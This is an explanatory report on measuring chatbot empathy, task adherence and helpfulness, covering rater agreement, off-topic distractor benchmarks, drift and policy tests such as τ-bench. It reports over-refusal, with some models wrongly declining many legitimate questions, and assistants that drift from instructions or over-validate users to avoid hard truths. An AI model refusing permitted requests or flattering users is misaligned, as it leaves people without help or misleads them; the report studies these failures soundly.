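In a study of LLM judges, Kumar and colleagues tested how consistently raters could apply these three schemes and a fourth, Empathetic Dialogues, which asks about empathy, relevance and fluency. They took 50 conversations from each scheme's dataset, 200 in all. Three experts answered every question, each giving 1,050 scores. The experts, who co-wrote the paper, were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar whom one of them had trained. The team compared the experts' scores with those of crowdworkers and three LLMs (Gemini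 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The median weighted kappa was 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, the model used for the main results, and 0.58 between the experts themselves. For experts and crowdworkers, the paper gives a median of 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another, but its figures for the individual questions support 0.33. Agreement varied widely from question to question.

| Question | Scheme | Between experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
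|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reactions | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

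Experts agree most about acts that are visible in the transcript. They can easily see whether a reply asks the person to say more, so they can disagree only about how well it asks. To score an interpretation, a coder has to work out what the person feels, whether the writer understood it, and whether the words show that understanding. The first two are not in the transcript. In one exchange, the experts rated "Being alone is difficult" as a weak interpretation because it paraphrased the person's situation. The crowdworker gave the same reply the top score but cited a different phrase, "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the writer.

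The figure of 0.29 may understate how well experts can agree on interpretations. One pair of experts reached 0.62, while the other two pairs reached 0.26 and 0.29. Those two pairs have one expert in common, who probably read the question differently from the others. The experts had only a brief overview of each scheme and no joint practice, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower bound. But training can also teach coders a shared convention that experts don't accept. The crowd scores for EPITOME came from coders whom Sharma and colleagues had trained, and those coders found strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations, against 20% for the experts.

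The LLM's 0.60 does not show that it outperformed the experts, who scored 0.58. Each expert was compared with one other expert, whereas the LLM was compared with the median of all three, which smooths out individual quirks. The LLM's prompt also included three example conversations scored by experts. It did badly on dismissed emotions, where no model got a kappa above 0.17. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, but rarity can't fully explain this result because the experts reached 0.49 on the same conversations. The gap is serious because deployers would particularly want to catch dismissive replies.

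Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts, giving higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the replies that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. Four crowdworkers each read "Yea, we all wish things were different" differently, as validating, encouraging, understanding or dismissive. Crowdworkers may have given writers credit for meaning well, and the people who had asked for support were similarly generous.

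The choice of statistic can also change the apparent level of agreement. To get a yes-or-no answer from a seven-point scale, a team has to choose a cutoff. For the question about feeling accepted, the F1 score between an expert and the crowd ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 depending on the cutoff, so reporting only the best one could make poor agreement look excellent.

Coders can agree closely on each question in a scheme even when the answers to those questions largely overlap. Perceived Empathy had the highest average agreement between experts of the four schemes (0.60), but eight of its nine questions overlapped as heavily as those in Empathetic Dialogues, with variance inflation factors above 10. Perhaps replies that make people feel seen also make them feel accepted, or perhaps coders form one overall impression and answer all nine questions from it. Either way, a rise in "validated" while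 "understood" stays flat is weak evidence that a chatbot has improved at one and not the other. The overlap matters less for a single total score, because averaging similar questions reduces random error.

Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports that the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. People wrote all the replies in these 200 conversations, which limits what the study can show about chatbots. Chatbot replies are usually more uniform than human ones, and if nearly every reply validates the user's feelings, coders have to judge the finer distinctions they agree on least.

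### Templates in empathic replies

Coding can also record the order in which empathic acts occur. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 of the replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 wrote the other 303. Five hundred people each rated four to eight replies for empathy and appropriateness on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20.

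To help explain the ratings, three coders labelled phrases with ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (offering a new way to see the situation), self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. Agreement between the coders on a shared sample of 100 replies was 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha), and one coder then labelled the rest. Each reply became a string of letters, such as PVA for a reply that paraphrases, validates and then advises.

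The team then looked for a pattern that fitted these strings. Shorter patterns fit more replies but describe less of each one. A search program proposed extensions that balanced coverage and detail, and the researchers chose among the best candidates. The template opens with an optional emotional expression, followed by paraphrasing and validation in any order, then an optional emotional expression or word of encouragement. It then alternates between two kinds of block, one containing advice, information and paraphrasing, and the other containing validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal.

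Because a template can fit the data it came from too closely, the team tested it on replies to 1,000 further posts, taken from newer models and from the most upvoted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. The table shows how many replies the longest version of the template matched, including those that followed a shorter version from start to finish, and how much of each matching reply it covered.

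| Writer | Replies matched | Share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| *First set* | | |
| People with psychology degrees | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| *Second set* | | |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The gap is real, but the template is looser than the word suggests, because its blocks allow seven of the ten tactics in fairly free order. It excludes self-disclosure, assistance and questioning, which the models in the first set rarely or never used. About 68% of the Reddit comments contained self-disclosure, and a personal story near the start is enough to stop a comment from matching the template. The 6.4% figure therefore partly reflects people talking about themselves. The instructions also differed, as the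 human writers in the first set were told to write as a close friend and the models as a "peer supporter".

All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on current ones. A new model can't be assumed to follow the template as closely as its predecessor, since the figure dropped from 90.1% for Qwen2.5 to 59.9% for Qwen3. Part of that drop may be noise, because an LLM labelled the second set and was unreliable on some tactics, with an F1 of only 0.45 for reappraisal.

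A response template that readers like at first may annoy them after several messages. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a tactic used in one turn was repeated in the next. It was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all older models. A standard measure of similarity in meaning showed almost no difference between people and models, because a chatbot can give different advice in two consecutive turns. Users were less willing to return to more repetitive conversations, though the correlation was weak (−0.29).

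### Length as a rival explanation

A long reply can look empathic because it suggests effort. Gueorguieva and colleagues note earlier findings that models write longer messages than people, and that readers may take the extra length as a sign of concern. The Perceived Empathy scheme encourages this inference because it includes a question about how much effort the writer made. Schemes like EPITOME also favor length because they never subtract points, so an extra sentence can raise a score but not lower it. On Lend an Ear, an extra sentence can lower the score, for example if it contains unwanted advice.

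Length does not explain why readers preferred the models' replies in the study of templates.

| Writer | Average words | Average tactics | Tactics per 100 words | Rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychology degrees | 234 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 4.20 |

Llama's replies were over a third shorter than the human ones but scored higher. All three models used more tactics in the same amount of text, which may be part of what readers liked. These are group averages, so longer replies could still get higher ratings within each group.

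A deployer comparing two assistants should at least report word counts next to empathy scores, and preferably compare replies of similar length. The deployer can also easily test the raters by adding a neutral sentence to Reply A, such as "A confirmation will arrive by email", and having people rate both versions. If the longer one scores higher for empathy, the raters are rewarding length. Dividing the score by the number of words is a poor remedy, because a very short reply such as "So sorry!" would then outscore almost every other reply.

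### When more empathy is worse

Every scheme described so far treats more validation as better, or at least no worse. In Northwestern University's account, Matthew Groh, who worked on both the Lend an Ear experiment and the study of LLM judges, warns against over-validation. One of his examples is a chatbot telling someone "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" to avoid a hard truth. Coders would probably rate that line highly for validation, but whether it is kind or harmful depends on what happened, which the transcript may not show.

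Even harmless empathy can be unwelcome. A customer who writes "Refund please, order 4471" has given no sign of wanting sympathy. Empathy therefore raises the same question of fit as formality does. Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose scoring the match between the empathy a user's message calls for (demand) and the empathy in the reply (supply). They would rate both messages on three qualities: emotional language, attention to the other person's point of view, and use of specific details. The score is

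appropriateness = 10 − |demand − α × supply|

where α is a number below 1. It reduces the supply because people rate a chatbot as less empathic than a human who uses similar words.

The proposal does not give a value for α or a way to combine the three qualities into one number. Suppose α is 0.8, Reply A has 0 units of empathy, and Reply B has 4.

| Customer's message | Demand | Reply A | Reply B |
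|---|---|---|---|
| "The present came late. Refund please." | 1 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| "My son cried on his birthday because his present hadn't come." | 5 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

Reply A is better for the brisk customer and Reply B for the upset one, but a scheme that scores only the amount of empathy would rate Reply B higher in both cases.

The formula penalises too much empathy as heavily as too little, although ignoring a person's distress is surely worse than being too warm to someone calm. The discount also favours chatbots that supply more empathy than users demand. With α at 0.8, for example, a demand of 5 calls for a supply of 6.25. But if users discount the empathy because they don't believe a machine can care, supplying more of it may not help.

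Demand is the hardest part to measure. People in distress sometimes write very little, and under the formula a terse message would count as a request for a terse answer. Automating the scores could add another error. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models which predict empathy scores tend to ignore the message being answered, and demand can't be measured without that message. Juan and colleagues have not yet tested the formula. They plan to try it on an existing set of conversations with empathy ratings, and expect to find that chatbots use too little of the detail people give them.

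## Measuring whether an assistant keeps to its task when the user diverts it

A reply can be warm and suitably formal but stray from the assistant's task. Suppose the customer in the refund exchange thanks the shop's assistant and adds, "Do you have a good recipe for a birthday cake?" This is a distractor turn, a user message that leads the conversation away from the assigned task.

| Response | Example | Who might count it as correct |
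|---|---|---|
| Comply | A full recipe | The developer of a general-purpose assistant, or a shop that sells baking ingredients |
| Refuse curtly | "I can only answer questions about refunds." | A tax office that wants fixed wording it can audit |
| Decline and return | "I can't help with recipes, I'm afraid. Your refund should arrive by Friday. Is there anything else about the order?" | Most customer-service departments |
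| Answer briefly and return | "Equal weights of butter, sugar, eggs and flour make a good sponge. Your refund should arrive by Friday." | A small shop that values goodwill |

Raters need a stated scope to score task adherence. If the system prompt is only "You are the refund assistant of an online shop", two careful raters could disagree about whether a brief answer to an off-topic question keeps to the task, and nothing in the transcript would show which of them is right.

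In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote full scopes for 21 test assistants. Each system prompt describes the assistant's main job, what it may and must not do, and a fallback reply for everything else. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) gives a real example, an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Its filter accepts questions about submissions and structural biology methods, and rejects sales pitches and job applications. It also accepts greetings, which would be off-topic under a strict reading of the scope.

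An assistant's score depends partly on how fully its system prompt states its scope. When Lei and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B only the first paragraph of a system prompt, it declined 18% of off-topic questions. With all eight paragraphs, it declined 71%. The first paragraph of their prompt for a bank assistant forbids transactions and financial, tax or legal advice but doesn't mention unrelated subjects, so an assistant given only that paragraph could answer a history question without breaking an explicit rule.

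### Planting distractors in a dialogue

A common way to test adherence is to add distractor turns to an otherwise ordinary conversation. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA built a dataset of such conversations for *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024). They chose nine domains, including banking, travel and health, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write 60 scenarios for each, such as booking a flight. The model also wrote topical instructions for every scenario, in the form of a system prompt that sets out the permitted subjects, the course of the conversation and the tone.

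A language model then wrote two on-topic dialogues per scenario, 1,080 in all, with about 20 turns each. Finally, it chose five places in each dialogue and wrote an off-topic user message, or distractor, for each. For example, after the assistant confirms a flight, the user asks "How do I get my pilot's license?" The team made one version of the dialogues and distractors with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model.

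The same data can train or test a model. For training, Sreedhar and colleagues paired every distractor with a stock refusal. They used the banking dialogues only for testing, so a model couldn't pass by memorising scenarios. Because the generated distractors seemed too easy, they also had two experts write five distractors for each of 20 banking dialogues.

The results use two standard measures. Recall is the share of distractors that the model declined. Precision is the share of its refusals that were responses to distractors rather than to legitimate messages. The generated distractors in the table come from GPT-4 Turbo.

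| Model | Recall, generated distractors | Recall, expert distractors | Precision, expert distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% | 94.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, before training | 22.9% | 10.1% | 62.5% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on GPT-4 dialogues | 99.2% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on Mixtral dialogues | 99.8% | 94.9% | 80.3% |

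Training made a large difference, but the scoring probably exaggerates it. The team detected refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", which the trained model had been taught to use. The other models also had instructions to use a stock refusal, but if one declined in its own words, the team may have scored it as going off task.

The generated distractors also rank the models in the wrong order. GPT-3.5 Turbo declined more of them than GPT-4 Turbo, but fewer of the experts' distractors. Two thirds of the generated distractors simply left the permitted topic, compared with one third of the experts'. The experts' messages were also closer in meaning to the assistant's previous turn, as a real customer's digression would often be.

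### Why one error rate is not enough

The two trained versions of NVIDIA's model make different mistakes. The one trained on Mixtral dialogues catches more of the experts' distractors, but about a fifth of the messages it refuses are legitimate. An assistant that refused every message would have perfect recall but be useless, so a test has to count both missed distractors and wrongful refusals.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 1,000 user turns, of which 100 are distractors.

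| | Assistant declines | Assistant answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor turns | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate turns | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The assistant declines 90% of the diversions and wrongly declines only 5% of the legitimate turns (45 out of 900). But a third of its refusals are mistakes (45 out of 135). Its overall accuracy of 94.5% doesn't show this, and an assistant that never declined anything would still score 90%.

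The share of mistaken refusals also depends on how often customers go off topic. If only 20 of the 1,000 turns were distractors, the same assistant would catch 18 of them and wrongly decline 49 of the 980 legitimate turns. Almost three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes, even though its two error rates hadn't changed. Precision from a test set therefore doesn't apply to a service with a different proportion of distractors, but the error rates do if the messages are similar.

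Each business has to decide how to weigh the two errors. An unwanted recipe does the shop little harm, while a mistaken refusal may leave a customer without their money. A bank might accept more mistaken refusals to keep its assistant from straying into investment advice.

### Results for newer models

Lei and colleagues measured both rates on newer models. They gave each of 21 assistants 50 legitimate questions in English and 3,351 off-topic ones. The benchmark's headline score also includes questions disguised to trick the assistant, which the table leaves out.

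| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Off-topic questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The strongest models of 2025 had nearly solved this version of the problem. There seem to be no published results for the newer models that lead in late 2026. Of the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku failed by answering almost anything, and Mistral 24B failed by declining over a quarter of the legitimate questions. If 10% of turns were distractors, as in the example above, about 71% of Mistral's refusals would be mistakes, compared with 8% of GPT-5's.

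Changes that make an assistant decline more off-topic questions can also make it decline legitimate ones. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 declined 98.4% of off-topic questions and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from declining 98.9% of off-topic questions to declining 100%, which a deployer who checked only those questions would have counted as an improvement. But its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%.

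### Borderline requests and polite returns

These high scores come from easy cases. The off-topic questions are multiple-choice exam questions, which hardly anyone would ask a bank's chatbot. GPT-5 wrote the legitimate questions, also as multiple choice, and Lei and colleagues kept only those that all three annotators judged to be within scope. This filtering makes the answer key reliable but removes the requests that an assistant is most likely to misjudge.

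Sreedhar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a customer who has just booked a flight to Miami. A request for a good book is plainly off-topic, but a question about the best beaches near Miami is natural to ask a travel company. Some of their experts' distractors are even harder to judge. In one, a customer closing a bank account asks, "Do you know how many pending transactions do I have?" Many bank employees would consider that part of closing the account, but an assistant that answers it fails the test item.

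The team also asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step about whether the last user message respected the scenario. It flagged 57.6% of the experts' distractors, only slightly more than the 52.5% it had declined in conversation. Most of its misses therefore seem to occur because it draws the scenario's boundary differently from the experts, rather than because it recognises a diversion and answers anyway. In some cases the model's boundary may be as defensible as the experts'. A deployer can find such cases by having several staff label the test messages independently. Where they disagree, the deployer needs to clarify the scope before counting the message for or against the assistant.

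The scope also needs a rule for emotional remarks. A user seeking a refund might say, "My son cried all evening." The remark isn't about the refund, but a stock refusal would be a terrible reply. Without a rule, an assistant could lose points for adherence by showing the empathy that earns it points on another test.

Most of these tests also ignore how the assistant declines. A search for refusal phrases scores "I can only answer questions about refunds" the same as a friendly sentence that leads back to the order. It can also count an on-topic reply as a refusal, since "I am sorry it missed the birthday" contains one of the phrases that Sreedhar and colleagues searched for. They also wrote some alternative training replies that redirect the user. In one, a customer making an international transfer asks how banks choose security questions, and the assistant comments briefly before returning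 to the customer's password reset.

To tell the four cake responses apart, a rater has to record separately whether the assistant gave the off-topic content and whether it returned to the task. The rater also has to score courtesy separately, and can use the tone scales described earlier. An LLM judge could do the rating if its reliability has been checked.

### Drift over a long conversation

An assistant that declines an off-topic request, such as one for a cake recipe, at the start of a conversation may grant it twenty messages later. Sreedhar and colleagues inserted distractors at different points in 20 dialogues. Mixtral engaged with 26% of the distractors at the first turn and 52% at the ninth, while GPT-4 Turbo's share rose only from 14% to 19%. The share for NVIDIA's model rose from 22% to 86% before training, but after training it was 2% at the ninth turn.

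Drift is an assistant's gradual departure from its system prompt as a conversation gets longer, and it can affect any instruction, including those on tone or language. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) describes an automatic way to measure it. Two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, one playing the user and the other the assistant. To test the assistant at a given round, a fixed probe question replaces the simulated user's next message. A program then checks the answer against the assistant's system prompt. If the prompt says to speak French, for example, the program estimates the probability that the answer is in French. Repeating this at every round shows how adherence changes over the conversation.

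According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), experiments with this method found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it influences the next reply less.

Recent studies still find drift, though its size varies greatly. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, followed 89% of the current rules at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Asking it to write out the current rules before each reply made it do worse, because its list was almost never correct. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions from users rather than deployers and found that accuracy fell by more than 11% over long conversations, even when the model had only one instruction to follow.

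*ContextEcho* (2026) put 25 probe questions to 23 models at 12 points in a long coding session. An LLM judge scored how much each answer still sounded like an assistant, from 0 to 3. The drift gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points across models, so the choice of model matters a great deal. These scores measure only manner, so a model could score perfectly while answering requests outside its task, such as requests for recipes.

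Some researchers measure drift without a rule to check against. In *SPASM* (2026), which deals with simulated characters, the score compares the answer to a probe at turn t with the answer to the same probe before the conversation began:

drift at turn t = 1 − cosine similarity between the two answers

The similarity is calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. This measure works for any character, but it counts every change in meaning as drift, even when a shop's assistant correctly answers "How is my refund going?" differently after sending the money. For a deployed assistant, a better probe is one whose correct answer stays the same throughout the conversation, such as the request for a cake recipe. The deployer can add this request to copies of the same conversation after one, five,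 ten and twenty turns and compare how often the assistant declines.

### Simulated customers and company policies

A customer can also divert an assistant without changing the subject. Suppose the shop refunds late deliveries only within 30 days, and a customer on day 45 keeps asking for a refund. The conversation stays on refunds, but an assistant that gives in has stopped following its instructions.

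Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 to test agents under such policies. An agent here is an assistant that can act through software, for instance by changing an order. A language model plays a customer with a persona and a goal, while the agent has a written policy and access to a database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes any of the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks if the database ends up exactly as it should and the replies contain all the required information. A program checks the replies by matching text.

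Sierra's τ²-bench followed in June 2025 with a telecom domain where the customer must also act, for example by restarting a phone. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each τ²-bench task requires the agent either to refuse a request or to make the correct change. In March 2026, τ³-bench added voice calls and a banking domain with 698 company documents.

The table shows the best leaderboard scores from OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page for airline tasks, Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* for telecom, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* for banking, and Sierra's *τ-voice* for voice.

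| Tasks | Date | Best model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | November 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% |
| Telecom | 2026 | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 | 99.1% |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | about 25% |
| Banking | December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |
| Voice | August 2025 | gpt-realtime-1.0 | 30% |
| Voice | April 2026 | grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 | 67% |

The leaders on these tests may not be the strongest models available. OpenRouter uses the airline test to compare the companies that host models rather than the models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the telecom and banking tests as legacy evaluations.

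The telecom tasks are now too easy to distinguish between good agents. The banking tasks are still hard, but mostly for reasons unrelated to adherence. When Sierra gave agents the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose only to 40%, and the company attributes the remaining failures to trouble understanding the documents and carrying out the right steps. An agent that misreads a policy and one that gives in to a customer both fail the task, so a deployer cannot tell from the overall score which problem to fix.

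Scores on the refusal tasks come closer to measuring adherence, but they are hard to interpret without the scores on the other tasks. When the correct outcome is no refund, the database should stay unchanged, and an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged. *PolicyGuide* notes that τ²-bench also checks written statements about the outcome, which should catch some of these cases. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show when an agent passes the refusal tasks only because it rarely acts.

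Consistency matters too, because customers can try again. The τ-bench family measures this with pass^k, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page defines as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Faulty tasks make older τ-bench scores less informative. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Sierra corrected many tasks for τ³-bench, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

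The simulated customers are a further weakness, because *Lost in Simulation* concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), both people and language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks and then rated the agent in a survey. Such a survey can detect rudeness that a database check misses, because an agent that answers the day-45 customer with a bare "No" leaves the same records as one that explains the policy kindly.

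A simulated customer whose only goal is a refund also has little reason to ask for a cake recipe. A deployer could instruct the simulated customer to ask for one halfway through the refund, then check both the assistant's reply and whether the refund still goes through.

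## Measuring helpfulness from ratings, comparisons and outcomes

A program can check whether a simulated customer's goal was met, but it has no predefined goal to check for a real customer. Measuring helpfulness therefore starts with deciding whose judgment to use. Suppose the shop's assistant sends Reply B, which promises the refund by Friday, but the bank doesn't pay it out until Monday. The customer likes the reply when it arrives. A staff member who knows how long banks take would object to the date. The shop's payment records show that the problem was solved. The user's opinion, an informed observer's assessment and the outcome can all differ, so each needs its own measurement.

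### Rating a reply on several attributes

Observers usually give their assessment as a rating. A single helpfulness score doesn't show the reasons for it, so in *HelpSteer* (2023) annotators also scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 4, for 21,362 replies. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. At least three people rated each reply, and two more joined if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. The table gives the weighted kappa between annotators at three stages.

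| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | Coherence | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.293 |
| After clearer guidelines and checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.536 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.548 | 0.428 | 0.427 |

Some of the improvement came from better guidelines, which explained, for example, how to score a reply to an unclear request. But the team also kept only the three closest ratings of each reply, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and dropped replies on which the raters still differed by more than two points. These steps removed about half of the ratings. A deployer who clarifies the guidelines but keeps every rating should expect less agreement than 0.791. Wang and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects personal preference, so the filtering may have removed replies that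 some people find helpful and others don't.

Agreement on coherence stayed low partly because the replies were so coherent. They averaged 3.64 out of 4, and such lopsided scores lower kappa.

Helpfulness and correctness were almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.94. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), but that doesn't prove that length had no influence on the annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators explained in writing why they preferred one reply to another, and an LLM sorted their explanations. Factors close to the five attributes appeared in 90.1% of the explanations, and style in only 5.9%. However, the guidelines had told the annotators to concentrate on substance, and people don't always know what swayed them.

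These annotators were not specialists either. They had no programming expertise, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code. To get expert ratings of refund replies, a deployer needs raters who know the shop's policy and how long banks take to process refunds.

### Turning choices into scores

Choosing the better of two replies is often easier than giving either one a score. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects such choices on a large scale. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons:

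P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models, and a program looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. If A wins 60% of the time, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, which is 0.405. If B has the same lead over C, the method predicts a gap of 0.81 between A and C, so A would beat C 69% of the time. It can make this prediction even if nobody has compared the two.

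Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), GPT-5 Chat came first with 1,113 points and Llama 4 Maverick shared twelfth place with 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer GPT-5 Chat's reply in about 66% of comparisons between the two, a more modest advantage than the gap in rank might suggest.

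### Separating style from strength

People may vote for a reply because it is longer or better laid out. Style control adds a term for this to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γz))

Here z measures a difference in style, such as how much longer A's reply is, and γ is the weight the program estimates for it from all the votes. If A wins 60% of the time, the total gap is 0.405. If extra length contributes 0.30 to that gap, the remaining gap is 0.105, and A would win only about 53% of the time at equal length.

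LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, describes the first version of its style control method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The method divides the difference in length between two replies by their combined length, then normalises the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the replies have 40 and 20 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) than when they have 520 and 500 (20/1,020 = 0.02). The method also controls for headings, lists and bold text.

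Scale AI uses a similar method on SEAL Showdown, where people compare two replies during an ordinary conversation. It also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer the slower reply, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. The table shows some changes in rank on the two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
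| | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

Length mattered most. On Showdown, a reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other reply won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In the Chatbot Arena analysis, the weight for length was 0.249 and the weight for lists only 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long replies tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length.

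The estimated effect of length may include some of the effect of quality in the same way. A worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, as LMSYS points out, so style control can subtract part of what makes a model useful. The 53% in the example is a reliable prediction only if nothing else that voters value rises with length. An experiment with padded replies, like the one suggested for empathy ratings, would test the effect of length better than a formula.

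Tone also affects votes, though much less than length. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) used an LLM to sort replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After controlling for length and formatting, the weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who asked for insults, as in "Roast me".

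These figures don't isolate tone completely. One of LMArena's examples of a negative reply criticises the wording of a riddle and then answers that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Voters could have rejected such a reply for its tone or its mistake.

The right correction also depends on the setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the plain formula for models with web search, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 the site added terms for two more biases in votes that interrupt an ordinary chat. People favoured the reply on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage.

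### Which traits people choose

Style control works best for features that a program can count. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examine 40 traits, including friendliness and empathy. They start with pairs of replies for which somebody has already recorded a preference. For each trait, an LLM judge picks the reply that shows more of it, or reports that the trait doesn't separate the two. The toolkit then calculates

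strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one reply as having more of the trait. κ is Cohen's kappa between the judge's picks and people's choices, with chance agreement set at 50%. Suppose the judge picks one reply as friendlier in 40 out of 100 pairs, and people preferred that reply in 28 of those 40. Relevance is then 0.40, κ is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, and strength, their product, is 0.16. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people tended to choose the reply with less of the trait.

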